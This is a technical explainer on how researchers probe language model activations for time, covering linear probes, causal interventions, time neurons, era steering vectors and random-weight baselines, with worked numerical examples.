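# How language models represent time in their activations: probes, directions and attention heads

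## What is a probe, and what could it mean for a language model to represent time?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. It computes these probabilities through many layers of intermediate results, long vectors of numbers that researchers call activations. Interpretability research studies what those numbers encode and how the model uses them, and time has become one of its test cases. Some researchers fit simple functions, usually linear probes, that recover from the activations alone the year in which a person died or a song came out. Others trace how a model arrives at an answer that depends on a date. People disagree about how much a successful probe proves, and much of the disagreement comes from the word "represent", which covers claims of very different strength.

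### From a prompt to a prediction

Most current language models are transformers. When a transformer receives the prompt "Cleopatra died in", a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here the tokens might be "Cle", "opatra", "died" and "in", depending on the model. Every token in the vocabulary has its own vector, called its embedding, which the model learned in training. In Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta, these vectors have 4,096 entries in the smallest model and 8,192 in the largest.

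From here on the prompt is a row of vectors, one per token, and each layer of the model updates every vector in the row. The running vector for a token is its residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the update in two steps (leaving out a rescaling that keeps the numbers in range):

x_mid = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

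The attention step runs several attention heads in parallel. For the current token, each head computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, with the weights summing to 1. It then averages those tokens' vectors using these weights, applies a linear map and adds the result to the current token's stream. The query and key matrices determine which tokens the head copies from, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result and multiplies by a second matrix. The entries between the two matrices are called neurons.

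Heads and MLPs only add to the stream, so the final vector is a sum of contributions, and a researcher can examine what each component added. MLPs process each token separately, so whatever the model has stored about Cleopatra can reach the word "in" only through attention heads. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at "in" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. Both "30" and "Alexandria" should get high probabilities, since Cleopatra died in Alexandria in 30 BC.

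Experiments on factual recall give a rough picture of what happens in between. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) describes how a model enriches the subject's vector, then uses attention to extract the requested attribute. Replacing the enriched vectors at the subject's tokens with early-layer vectors lowered the extraction rate in GPT-2 by up to 50%. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) sorts the heads that act at the last token by what they attend to. Subject heads attend mostly to the subject (here "Cleopatra"), relation heads mostly to the words for the relation ("died in"), and mixed heads to both. The outputs of these heads add up to the answer, though subject heads also extract attributes other than the requested one.

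It is less certain that models process dates the same way. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) expect that similar or identical components build the model's information about dates, but they did not test this.

### The linear probe

A linear probe is a linear function that a researcher fits to a model's activations to predict a label, while the model stays frozen. In a typical example, Gurnee and Tegmark ran thousands of names, such as "Cleopatra", through Llama-2 models and saved the residual stream at the last token of each name. They then fitted a separate probe at every layer to predict the person's year of death.

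Put the activations for n names into a matrix A, with one row per name, and the years into a column Y. The probe is a list of weights W, one for each entry of the vector, and its predictions are AW. Ridge regression picks the weights that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. The minimum has a closed form:

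W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

For example, suppose three people who died in 1700, 1800 and 1900 have the two-entry activations (−1, 0.5), (0, −1) and (1, 0.5). The activations already average to zero, so we only need to subtract the mean year, 1800, from the years, which leaves −100, 0 and 100. Then AᵀA is a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1.5, and AᵀY is (200, 0). With λ = 0 the weights are (100, 0), so the predicted year depends only on the first entry. The bias is the mean year, 1800. For a new activation of (0.4, 0.2), the probe predicts 100 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.2 + 1800 = 1840.

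The probe's perfect fit to the three training names is not evidence that the activations represent time, because two weights and a bias can match any three labels on these points, even random years. Real probes have thousands of weights, so they can match arbitrary labels on many more names. Researchers therefore split the names into a training set, which they use to fit the probe and choose λ, and a test set, which they use only for scoring.

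The usual score is R², the share of the variation in the true years that the predictions explain:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is a true year, ŷ the prediction for it and ȳ the mean. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing the mean every time, and on test data the value can go below 0. Spearman's rank correlation asks for less, only that the predictions put the names in the right order. The two can come apart. Set λ = 2 in the example and the weights shrink to (50, 0), so the three training names read as 1750, 1800 and 1850. The order is still perfect and the rank correlation is 1, but R² has dropped to 0.75. A high rank correlation with a mediocre R² suggests that the activations hold the order of events more reliably than the calendar years.

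### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is that models store information linearly, which would make linear probes a sensible tool. In Gurnee and Tegmark's version, one can measure the presence or strength of a feature by projecting the activation onto a fixed vector, the feature's direction. This direction need not line up with a single neuron. A model can represent more features than it has neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, and then one neuron responds to many unrelated features.

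Other papers define the linear representation hypothesis differently. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises it as the claim that the activation h is a sum of concept vectors, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a behavioural definition for yes-or-no attributes, in which moving the activation along the attribute's direction makes the attribute more probable. If a probe reads a year well but moving the activation along the probe's direction doesn't change the model's behaviour, the year could satisfy the projection version but not the behavioural one. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same.

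Time is an awkward case because a year is a continuous quantity, while most of the evidence that Gurnee and Tegmark could draw on concerned features that are on or off, or that fall into categories. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a change of angle can carry meaning, as well as a distance along a line. Angles matter for anything that repeats, like the days of the week.

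### Five senses of time

"Time" is at least five different labels that a researcher might try to predict.

| Sense | Example prompt | What settles the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Date of a person or event | "Cleopatra died in" | The historical record |
| Place in a cycle | "Two days after Saturday comes" | The calendar, which starts again after its last day |
| Order in a text | "Ana arrived, then Ben, then Carl. The second to arrive was" | The prompt itself |
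| Order of learning | "Marta Velin was born in", where Marta is an invented person who appears only in the last batch of training data | The log of the training run |
| The present year | "The current year is" | The day on which someone runs the model |

For order of learning, the prompt only mentions the name. The probe has to predict when the model was first trained on text about Marta, which no text has to mention. The present year is unusual for a different reason, because people keep using the model after the cutoff date of its training data.

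One token can have several of these kinds of time at once. "Cleopatra" in the third sentence of a biography has a historical date, a position in the text and a history in training. These can also be correlated. In a chronicle that lists kings in order of reign, dates increase with position in the text, so a probe for one will score well on the other.

### Decodable, used, located

In machine learning, "representation" is often another word for an activation, and in that sense a model represents everything it processes. Philosophers require more, and Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets three criteria for activations to represent a property: the activations carry information about the property, the model uses that information for its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property. If activations can misrepresent a date, that error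 could explain a false date in the model's answer.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, shows why carrying information about something is not enough to represent it. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, and also about the ink in stock at the factory that printed it. On Yetman's account, the map represents the streets but not the ink, because only the information about the streets plays a part in how the traveller behaves.

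For dates in language models, this comes to three claims of rising strength:

- The information can be decoded. A probe fitted to other people's names gives roughly the right year for Cleopatra.
- The model uses it. Change that part of the activation, and the year in the model's answer changes to match.
- We know which components compute it: which MLPs write the date into Cleopatra's vector, say, and which heads carry it to the word "in".

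A probe supports only the claim that information can be decoded from a model's activations. To find out what the model uses, one has to change something inside it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) draws on Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which places intervention above association and on which evidence at one level does not justify claims at the next. Inspecting the probe's weights more closely does not solve this problem. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) broke a probe for true and false statements into finer features and found that the features best aligned with the probe need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour.

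### The causal tests

Ablation removes part of a model's computation, such as a whole head or a single direction, and measures how much worse the model performs. In the worked example, erasing the date direction turns (1, 0.5) into (0, 0.5), and the probe then reads every activation as 1800. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) summarises a test by Elazar and colleagues that uses a probe to find the direction, removes it, and measures the drop in performance. If performance doesn't drop, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may also hold the same information along another direction.

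An interchange intervention, or activation patching, replaces an activation with its value from another prompt. For example, a researcher can save the vector at Napoleon's name at some layer while the model processes "Napoleon died in", then insert it at the same layer while the model processes "Cleopatra died in". If the model now favours 1821, the vector carried information that later layers use to produce the answer. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) scores a set of such swaps by the share in which the network's output changes exactly as a simple hypothesised algorithm predicts.

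Swapping the whole vector changes too much, though, because Napoleon's vector contains information about his country and career as well as his dates. Geiger and colleagues introduce distributed alignment search, a method that learns which part of the vector to swap. It rotates the vector, swaps a few of the rotated coordinates, reverses the rotation and runs the rest of the model. It adjusts the rotation by gradient descent until the swaps have the predicted effects. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as patching in a transformed basis, with a leftover subspace for activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

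A toy example from Geiger and colleagues shows why the rotation matters. A tiny network computes "p and q", with 1 for true and 0 for false. It rotates the input pair by 20°, adds the two hidden values and subtracts 1.8, and a positive total means true. The hidden values are −0.34 and 0.94 for the input (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 for (1, 1). If the first hidden neuron held p, replacing −0.34 with 0.60 in the first run should change the answer to true. But 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 is −0.26, so the answer stays false. If we instead undo the rotation in both runs, copy the first coordinate from the second run to the first, and rotate again, the answer becomes true. The network therefore holds p separately, in a direction that lines up with neither neuron.

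A subspace can get a perfect score without separately representing the relation being tested. On a task about whether one word entails another, the search found a subspace that passed every swap test, but it held the identities of the two words and no separate record of the relation between them. A subspace for "which event came first" might likewise hold just the two dates.

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations, or fixing part of them at a chosen value, to see whether the output changes accordingly. Gurnee and Tegmark fixed the value of a single neuron in the smallest Llama-2 model while it completed prompts saying that a given song, film or book "was written in 19". By varying that value, they could change the predicted decade. However, Joshi and colleagues point to cases where a probe is accurate but steering along the same direction doesn't reliably change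 the model's behaviour.

Circuit analysis addresses the claim about components. Researchers treat attention heads and MLPs as nodes in a network and look for a small set of connections that preserves the behaviour when they ablate or patch all the others. They found temporal heads this way, which are attention heads that matter for facts that change with the year. Zhang and colleagues caution that a circuit is always relative to one behaviour, one measure of success and one set of contrasting prompts, and a different choice may identify different components.

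Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, ran nearly all of these tests on models small enough to check. They trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer to close nested brackets, as in ([{}]). The right closing bracket depends on the most recent bracket that is still open. Probes could also decode how deeply nested each position was, and how far apart two brackets stood in the nesting structure. Erasing the nesting-depth direction did not hurt performance on the harder versions of the task, and erasing a small subspace for distance barely hurt it. Blocking the second layer's attention to the one matching bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for blocking a randomly chosen connection. Patching showed that the critical step happens in the second layer's attention,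 because restoring clean activations fully recovered performance after that point but not at all before it.

Further interventions inside the attention head showed that the directions for nesting depth and distance do help to compute where the head attends. The models are also tiny, and the task depends on retrieving a single token, which favours attention as the explanation.

A model can also use information that a probe reads poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision models that count objects in an image. In the middle layers, activations at the objects influenced the predicted count, although a linear probe could read the count from them only weakly. In the final layers, the probe read the count well, but those activations no longer affected the answer. So causal tests are still worth running at layers where a probe for dates scores poorly.

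## Can the date of a person, a work or a news story be read from a model's activations?

The answer is roughly yes for well-known names. In Gurnee and Tegmark's experiments, a linear probe on the largest Llama-2 model predicts when historical figures died with an R² of 0.835 on names the probe was not trained on, and it does slightly better on the release dates of songs, films and books. Much of the later work on dates repeats or disputes these experiments. The dispute is mostly about whether the model itself has a timeline or the probe assembles one from looser associations between names and periods.

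### The experiment

Gurnee and Tegmark built three lists of dated items. The list of historical figures has 37,539 people who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, with no more than the 350 most famous from each decade. The list of works has 31,321 songs, films and books released from 1950 to 2020. Each title comes with its creator, as in "Stephen King's It", because many titles are too generic to identify a work on their own. The list of news stories has 28,389 New York Times headlines from 2010 to 2020. To get headlines about datable events, they used only those from desks such as Foreign, Politics and Obituaries, and dropped any with a question mark.

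Some musicians have many songs in the list of works. If an artist's songs were split between the training and test data, a probe could date the test songs by recognising the artist. To prevent this, each creator's works were all placed on the same side of the split.

Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names through Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and through Pythia, a family of open models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The accuracy of probes at the last token of each name rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Probes were more accurate on larger models, and much more accurate on Llama-2 than on Pythia. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect the gap between the two families exists because Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens of text and Pythia on 300 billion.

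The table gives R² on test names at 60% of each model's depth, first for the linear probe and then for a nonlinear probe with 256 hidden neurons.

| Model | Historical figures | Works | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 0.785 / 0.775 | 0.788 / 0.746 | 0.564 / 0.467 |
| Llama-2-13b | 0.804 / 0.818 | 0.806 / 0.808 | 0.645 / 0.656 |
| Llama-2-70b | 0.835 / 0.839 | 0.885 / 0.884 | 0.746 / 0.739 |

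The second number is never clearly higher than the first, and on the smallest model it is lower in every column. It should be clearly higher if the activations held dates in a form that only a nonlinear function could read.

R² depends on how widely the dates are spread, so the same score can correspond to very different errors in years. If the headlines fall evenly across their decade, an R² of 0.746 corresponds to a typical error of about a year and a half. For historical figures, Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the death-year experiment on Llama-2-7b and found a median error of 95 years with an R² of 0.78.

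Gurnee and Tegmark also varied the text around the name. Putting a question such as "What was the release date of" before it made little or no difference, so the model seems to recall the date with or without the question. They had partly expected this, because when a model processes "Cleopatra", the words that determine which facts are needed may not have appeared yet. But putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy by a surprising amount. Writing the name in capitals also lowered accuracy, though less, probably because it interferes with how the model combines the name's tokens. For headlines, accuracy improved when they added a full stop and read the activation there instead of at the last word. They take this as a sign that the model summarizes a sentence at its final full stop. A poor score at one token is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the date, since the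 date may be easier to read at another token.

### Does the probe build the timeline itself?

A high R² does not show that the activations put dates in order. Suppose Llama-2 has a separate direction for each century, active for people who died in that century and inactive for everyone else. A probe could then compute

predicted year = 1650·m₁₇ + 1750·m₁₈ + 1850·m₁₉ + …

where m₁₈ is 1 for people who died in the 18th century and 0 for others. This would place everybody within about fifty years of the right date, yet nothing in the activations would put the 18th century between the 17th and the 19th. The order would come entirely from the labels that the researcher supplied. Gurnee and Tegmark raise this objection against their own results, with countries in place of centuries.

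One test leaves a whole block of time out of the probe's training data, such as all deaths in one century, and then scores the probe on that block. Suppose the missing block is the 1700s. If the model only has a separate feature for membership in each century, no name in the training set activates the 1700s feature, m₁₈, so ridge regression gives it a weight of zero and the probe predicts a year near the training average for everyone who died in that century. If the activations change gradually with the date, the probe can interpolate from the neighbouring centuries.

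They scored this test with a measure called proximity error. For Cleopatra, it is the share of names whose predicted dates lie closer to 30 BC than her own predicted date does. Random guessing gives 0.5 and lower is better. These are the results for Llama-2-70b, where the blocks are centuries for the figures, decades for the works and single years for the headlines:

| | Historical figures | Works | Headlines |
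|---|---|---|---|
| Block included in training | 0.115 | 0.105 | 0.182 |
| Block left out | 0.119 | 0.122 | 0.200 |
| Entity type included in training | 0.149 | 0.159 | 0.144 |
| Entity type left out | 0.149 | 0.271 | 0.219 |

Leaving a century out of the probe's training data hardly changed the error, whereas leaving out a country more than doubled the error on the world map, from 0.071 to 0.164. So the simple version of the objection, that the model has an isolated feature for each century, looks wrong for time.

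A probe could also work by adding together unrelated date directions, such as one for books and another for films. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probe without one type of entity and then tested it on that type (lower half of the table). The probe predicted dates well for historical figures. Its predictions for works were less accurate, though still in roughly the right order. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that these predictions are off by a constant amount, because books, films and songs are distributed differently over the years.

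Gurnee and Tegmark call the evidence from left-out blocks weak. A collection of overlapping period features could pass the test without any underlying timeline, and they concede that they can't rule this out. For example, China's Qing dynasty ran from 1644 to 1912, so a probe can learn the weight of a "Qing" feature from people who died in the 17th and 19th centuries and then apply it to the 18th. Gurnee and Tegmark guess that the model mixes a timeline with period features, using a grid of reference points at several levels of detail and representing each date as a blend of the nearest points.

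They also fitted probes to just the few directions along which the activations vary most. These were enough to put the predictions in nearly the right order, but R² lagged well behind. They took this as evidence that the order of dates is a prominent feature of the activations, and that the probe needs its extra weights mainly to convert the model's own scale into calendar years.

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, looked for period features directly. An ordinary probe has a fixed target, the year z. Modell's method searches over smooth functions of the year, f(z), for those that a linear function of the activation x predicts best. It minimises

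Σ(f(z) − w·x − b)² + a penalty on large weights + a penalty on wiggly functions

where f must have mean 0 and variance 1, because otherwise f = 0 would win. The search then repeats for functions uncorrelated with those it has already found. On 29,503 of the works, in Llama-2-7b, it turned up several such functions, and the activations predict some of them better than the year itself. Suitable combinations of the top five roughly single out individual decades from the 1950s to the 2010s.

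So features for decades exist in the sense that a linear function can pick them out. But the model may not store the decades separately, because a linear function can also isolate one stretch of a curve that bends through several dimensions. Modell's results are consistent with the years forming such a curve.

### How much do plain word associations explain?

The words that people use around a name can also indicate its period. In *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, Sebastian Ruder found the map-like results unsurprising because much older word vectors already encode geographic relations. He suggested that such studies take their baselines from that earlier work. The paper reports no score for an untrained network either.

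Barenholtz made the comparison with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that summarise which other words a word tends to appear with. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each historical figure's name and fitted the same kind of probe to the same people. The probe reached an R² of 0.42 to 0.57, depending on the set of vectors, compared with 0.78 for Llama-2-7b. The probe can therefore predict about half of the variation in death years from the words in people's names, without a language model.

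Much of the remaining gap comes from knowing who the person is. Barenholtz used static vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, computed from the words around links to each article and from the articles it is linked with. On the 63% of figures that have such a vector, these vectors scored 0.80 and Llama-2-7b scored 0.82. The comparison somewhat favours the article vectors, because someone has already matched each name to the right person, while Llama-2 has to identify the person from the name. Still, it shows that the associations of a correctly identified person are enough for a good death-year score.

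Barenholtz also argues that the model's advantage comes mostly from placing people in roughly the right century. Differences between centuries account for 99.6% of the variation in death years, and within a century the predictions of Llama-2-7b correlate with the true dates at only 0.12.

That correlation could come from either a set of period features or a smooth but imprecise timeline. Dates spread evenly over a century have a standard deviation of about 29 years. If this spread accounts for 0.4% of the total variance, the standard deviation of the whole list is around 460 years. If a probe followed a smooth timeline with an R² of 0.78 and equally large errors at every date, its predictions within a century would correlate with the true dates at about 0.12, which is what Barenholtz measured. The same calculation gives 0.10 for Pythia-2.8b and 0.06 for GloVe, a set of word vectors, where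 the measured values are 0.10 and 0.05.

The test with missing periods is more informative. Barenholtz divided the figures by death year into five blocks of equal size and left out each block in turn. R² fell to 0.19 for Llama-2-7b and 0.11 for Pythia-2.8b, and it was negative for the two sets of word vectors and for the article vectors. The language models therefore kept some ability to date people from a missing period, while the static vectors did not. These results are much worse than in the original test, where leaving out a century made almost no difference. However, a fifth of the list is a much larger gap, and for the earliest and latest blocks the probe has to extrapolate beyond all its training dates. A constant offset in the predictions also lowers R², but can have less effect on proximity error.

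### Time neurons

None of this shows that the model uses the date. To look for evidence that it does, Gurnee and Tegmark searched for single neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe. They found several whose activations track dates across all the entity types in their lists. These "time neurons" formed during ordinary next-word training, without anyone training them to predict dates.

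One of these neurons is L19.3610, neuron 3,610 in layer 19 of Llama-2-7b, which correlates with the release dates of works at 0.77. In the "was written in 19" experiment, Gurnee and Tegmark held it at a fixed value on every token, and varying that value changed the predicted decade for a famous song, a film and a book. For comparison, they also intervened on nine other neurons from the layer.

The experiment doesn't show exactly what the neuron does. It fixed the neuron's value everywhere, including at the final "19", where the model chooses the next digit. The neuron might change the date the model has attached to the song, or it might simply favour some digits over others at the last step. Fixing its value only on the words of the title would help distinguish these possibilities.

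They also set time neurons to zero while the model read Wikipedia articles, and listed the ten predictions that got worse by the most for each neuron. For L19.3610, only two of the ten were digits of a year. One was the "7" after "1958–19", which became about 2.5 times less likely. Most of the others were words in song or album titles. For another time neuron, L18.9387, none of the ten was a digit, and nine were words in titles, many of them from the early 1990s. The model may use the date to predict the titles, or the neurons may respond to something narrower than time, such as the pop music of a certain period.

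Modell ran a related intervention using the whole curve of release years instead of one neuron. Adding vectors along this curve to the activations at a given layer pushed the model's completions towards a chosen release year. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that the release dates encoded in Llama-2-7b's activations affect its output as well as being decodable. Neither experiment tested the death years of historical figures or the dates of headlines.

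### Marcus's objection

Soon after the original paper appeared, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *muddles about models*, accepted its results but rejected its conclusion. The abstract he quotes claimed that language models learn "literal world models", which a later version softened to "basic ingredients of a world model". Marcus answered that correlations are not causal, semantic models. He added that researchers had recovered rough geography from word statistics as early as 2009, and nobody concluded that those statistics contained a map. He also pointed to the paper's map, where the probe puts dozens of North American cities in the Atlantic Ocean.

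His colleague Ernest Davis proposed checking this by asking the model for the distance between a city that the probe puts in the ocean and one that it places correctly. If the model relies on the position that the probe found, its answer should be wrong by a matching amount. Davis was very confident that it would not be, which he said would mean that the model isn't using the map.

The same test would work for dates. A researcher could find someone whose death the probe misdates by two centuries, then ask the model whether that person could have met someone else. If the model relies on the date in the activation, its answer should reflect the probe's error.

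The neuron experiment partly answers the objection by showing that something correlated with dates also causally affects what the model writes about dates, at least in this case. It doesn't address Davis's point, because completing "was written in 19" only requires reporting a date. A model of history should also support inferences from dates, such as who could have influenced whom, and no one tested that with the time neurons. The closest evidence comes from *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), which reports that a small subspace for a year given in the prompt causally affects the tense of the verb that follows.

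Marcus has not changed his mind, and in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* he described the inability to build and maintain models of the world as perhaps a more basic flaw than failures of reasoning. Quanta Magazine took a similar view of the wider debate in 2025, describing what today's systems learn as "bags of heuristics", or rules of thumb that don't form a consistent whole.

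### Newer models

Barenholtz and Modell both reused Llama-2-7b and the original lists. Research on newer models has mostly addressed other questions. *The Other Mind* (2025), for example, trained linear probes on models as large as Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B to predict the distance between two years in the prompt, not the date of anything named there.

In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) studied commercial embedding models, which turn a whole text into one output vector and whose inner layers users can't access. They took US State of the Union speeches from 1988 to 2019, chose three pairs of speeches far apart in time, and added up the differences between the vectors in each pair. The sum gave them a time axis, and they ranked the speeches by how closely their vectors aligned with it. With a model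 from Voyage AI, the ranking reached a Kendall's τ of 0.79, meaning it put about 90% of all pairs of speeches in the right order. An older OpenAI model reached 0.59.

Feuerstein and colleagues repeated this with a newspaper's world news from May 2020 to October 2025. The axis ordered days well when they fell between the dates used to build it, but failed on days before or after. They conclude that it reflects the changing content of the news in that period, not a universal direction for time. For instance, an axis built on news from 2020 to 2022 might well run from lockdowns to the war in Ukraine, which would be little help in ordering days in 2025. In preliminary checks, some signal remained when they masked years, events and people's names, so explicit dates don't fully explain the result.

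### Steering a model into the past

An, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Time Travel Engine*, tried to change the period that a model writes from. This period differs from the date of a named person or work because it covers the language and knowledge of an imagined speaker. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and two versions of Qwen2.5-14B. They divided English into Old (450–1150), Middle (1150–1500), Early Modern (1500–1700) and Modern, and did the same for Chinese with different dates.

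To get a vector for an era, they instructed the model to answer as someone living then and gave it 15 tasks, such as describing a spring morning or explaining how to treat a fever. They averaged the activations over its answers and subtracted the average for the same tasks in a modern persona. While the model generated new text, they added this vector v to the activation h:

h_new = h + λ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

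With λ between 0.05 and 0.15, the push is 5% to 15% of the activation's length. Other versions mixed in averages from real historical texts, or used a smooth curve through the vectors for the four eras to get vectors for points in between.

The vectors clearly changed the models' writing style. The base Qwen model with an Early Modern vector began its answer to a question about how to live a good life with "Thou shalt know thyselfe first". The vectors also helped the models predict real texts from the matching era.

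The effect on knowledge is much less certain. An and colleagues asked the models for lists of things such as philosophers and inventions, and counted how many came from after the target era. With the base Qwen model, the simple vectors gave a rate of 0.338, and the curve combined with real texts lowered it to 0.260. But the standard deviations are above 0.3, about as large as the rates. On Llama-3.1 the combined method did worse, with a rate of 0.420 compared with 0.187 for the simple vectors. These numbers give little support to the claim that eras lie on a continuous curve, and a smooth curve can be drawn through any four points.

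An and colleagues also tried to separate period from style. They took sentences with the same meaning in old and modern wording, found the main directions in which their activations differ, and removed those directions from the era vectors. With the combined method on base Qwen, the rate of anachronisms fell slightly, from 0.193 to 0.169. On Gemma-2 it rose with every method, and for the Old era removing the style weakened the block on later knowledge. They list the entanglement of period and style as a limitation.

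When they added an Old English vector while the model processed a Chinese prompt, the model answered in Old English. This is further evidence that the vector carries a language as well as a period, so steering with it cannot show whether the model has a separate direction for the date.

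## When does a high probe score mislead?

A probe can read dates quite accurately from an untrained language model. Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, fitted a probe for the day of the year to Pythia-1.4B at eight stages of its training. R² was 0.956 before the first training step, when the weights were still random, and 0.998 at the end of training. This is a single result from an unreviewed preprint, but a few lines of algebra show why we should expect something like it.

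### Twelve names, twelve vectors

An untrained model gives each month name its own random vector. Call these vectors e₁ to e₁₂ and stack them as the rows of a matrix E, which has 12 rows and thousands of columns. Twelve random vectors of that length are linearly independent, so the 12 × 12 matrix EEᵀ has an inverse. Now pick any twelve labels y and set the probe's weights to

W = Eᵀ(EEᵀ)⁻¹y

The predictions are then

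EW = EEᵀ(EEᵀ)⁻¹y = y

The probe fits the months exactly whether the labels are their places in the calendar, their places in the alphabet or random numbers. Testing it on new sentences doesn't help if every month also appears in the training sentences, because "March" has the same vector in both. Later layers mix in information from other words, but layers with random weights rarely make two months indistinguishable.

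Leaving a month out of training altogether removes the effect. Suppose we fit the probe to January to November, whose average label is 6, and test it on December. When λ is small, ridge regression builds its weights out of the training vectors, so the prediction for December is

6 + a₁(e₁₂·e₁) + a₂(e₁₂·e₂) + … + a₁₁(e₁₂·e₁₁)

for some numbers a₁ to a₁₁. Random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly perpendicular, so all these dot products are close to zero and the prediction is close to 6. With 2,304 entries it would typically miss 6 by about 0.2. The probe puts December in June. To do better, it needs December's vector to have some systematic relation to the other eleven, and that relation is what a claim about a represented calendar is really about. Gurnee and Tegmark's test with left-out centuries follows the same logic.

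Testing a probe on held-out values is a weaker safeguard when those values share tokens with the training values. If a tokenizer splits 1987 into "19" and "87", a probe that never saw 1987 has probably seen both pieces in other years, and it can estimate the year by adding up their contributions, even in a random network. Names cause a similar problem, since a probe can learn from the training names roughly when people called Ludwig tended to die. Comparing against a probe on an untrained network reveals both problems, because that probe gets the same tokens but nothing the model learned in training. Studies of the current year and of time-reinstatement heads include random-weights controls.

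Fadnavis and colleagues divided their dates so that every month appeared in the training data, which is the condition under which the algebra applies. Their probe predicts the sine and cosine of a date's angle on a circle of 365 days. Suppose a probe knows only the month and always predicts the average position for that month. With twelve equal months its R² would be

(sin(π/12) / (π/12))² ≈ 0.977

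So the score of 0.956 on random weights requires nothing beyond recognising the month's name.

The same calculation shows that training made the date more readable. The trained network's score of 0.998 is higher than the month alone can give, and the unexplained share of the variation fell from 4.4% to 0.2%, roughly a twentyfold drop. Fadnavis and colleagues conclude in their preprint that the probe's score is uninformative about learning because it hardly moves. The score does show the improvement, but only when compared with an untrained network's.

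### How much could the probe have memorised?

A probe with many adjustable weights may learn the task by itself, using the activations only to recognise which word it is looking at. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their probes read the activation at each word of a sentence and predicted one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it occurs. A probe has to learn these tags word by word. Selectivity is the gap between the two scores:

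selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer got 97.3% of the real tags right but also 92.8% of the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Because it could learn random tags nearly as well as real ones, its high score is weak evidence of what ELMo encodes. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered its accuracy on the real tags.

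Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe scored 0.6 points higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that this is because words are easier to identify from the first layer. Someone looking for the layer where a model "stores" dates could likewise be misled by a probe that scores well because a layer makes words easy to identify.

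For dates, selectivity depends on whether the random labels are assigned to months or to individual dates. If we give each month a random value, a probe on the untrained network fits the random values as well as the real ones, so selectivity is about zero, as it should be. If we give each of the 365 dates its own random value and test on new dates, the probe can't predict the random values, but it still reaches an R² of about 0.95 on the real task by using the month's name. Selectivity is then high, even though the network has learned nothing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to show that the representation genuinely encodes the property. Here that would be true only in the sense that the activations encode the month's name. Hewitt and Liang proposed selectivity as a complement to random baselines, and this example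 shows why it can't replace them.

Hewitt and Liang note that, apart from lucky guesses, a probe can only get the control task's random tags right for words it saw in training. Gurnee and Tegmark tested on people who weren't in the training set, so a control that gave each person a random year would score about zero with any probe. Selectivity, the real score minus the control score, would then add no information.

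Other researchers object to the control task itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the task differs from real language in more than its randomness. "March" would have one fixed tag, whether it means a month or a walk, so the best strategy is simply to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports conflicting results. Its probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that activations cannot contain information about random labels. That assumption fails in the month example, because an activation that identifies the month also identifies whatever label we have attached to it.

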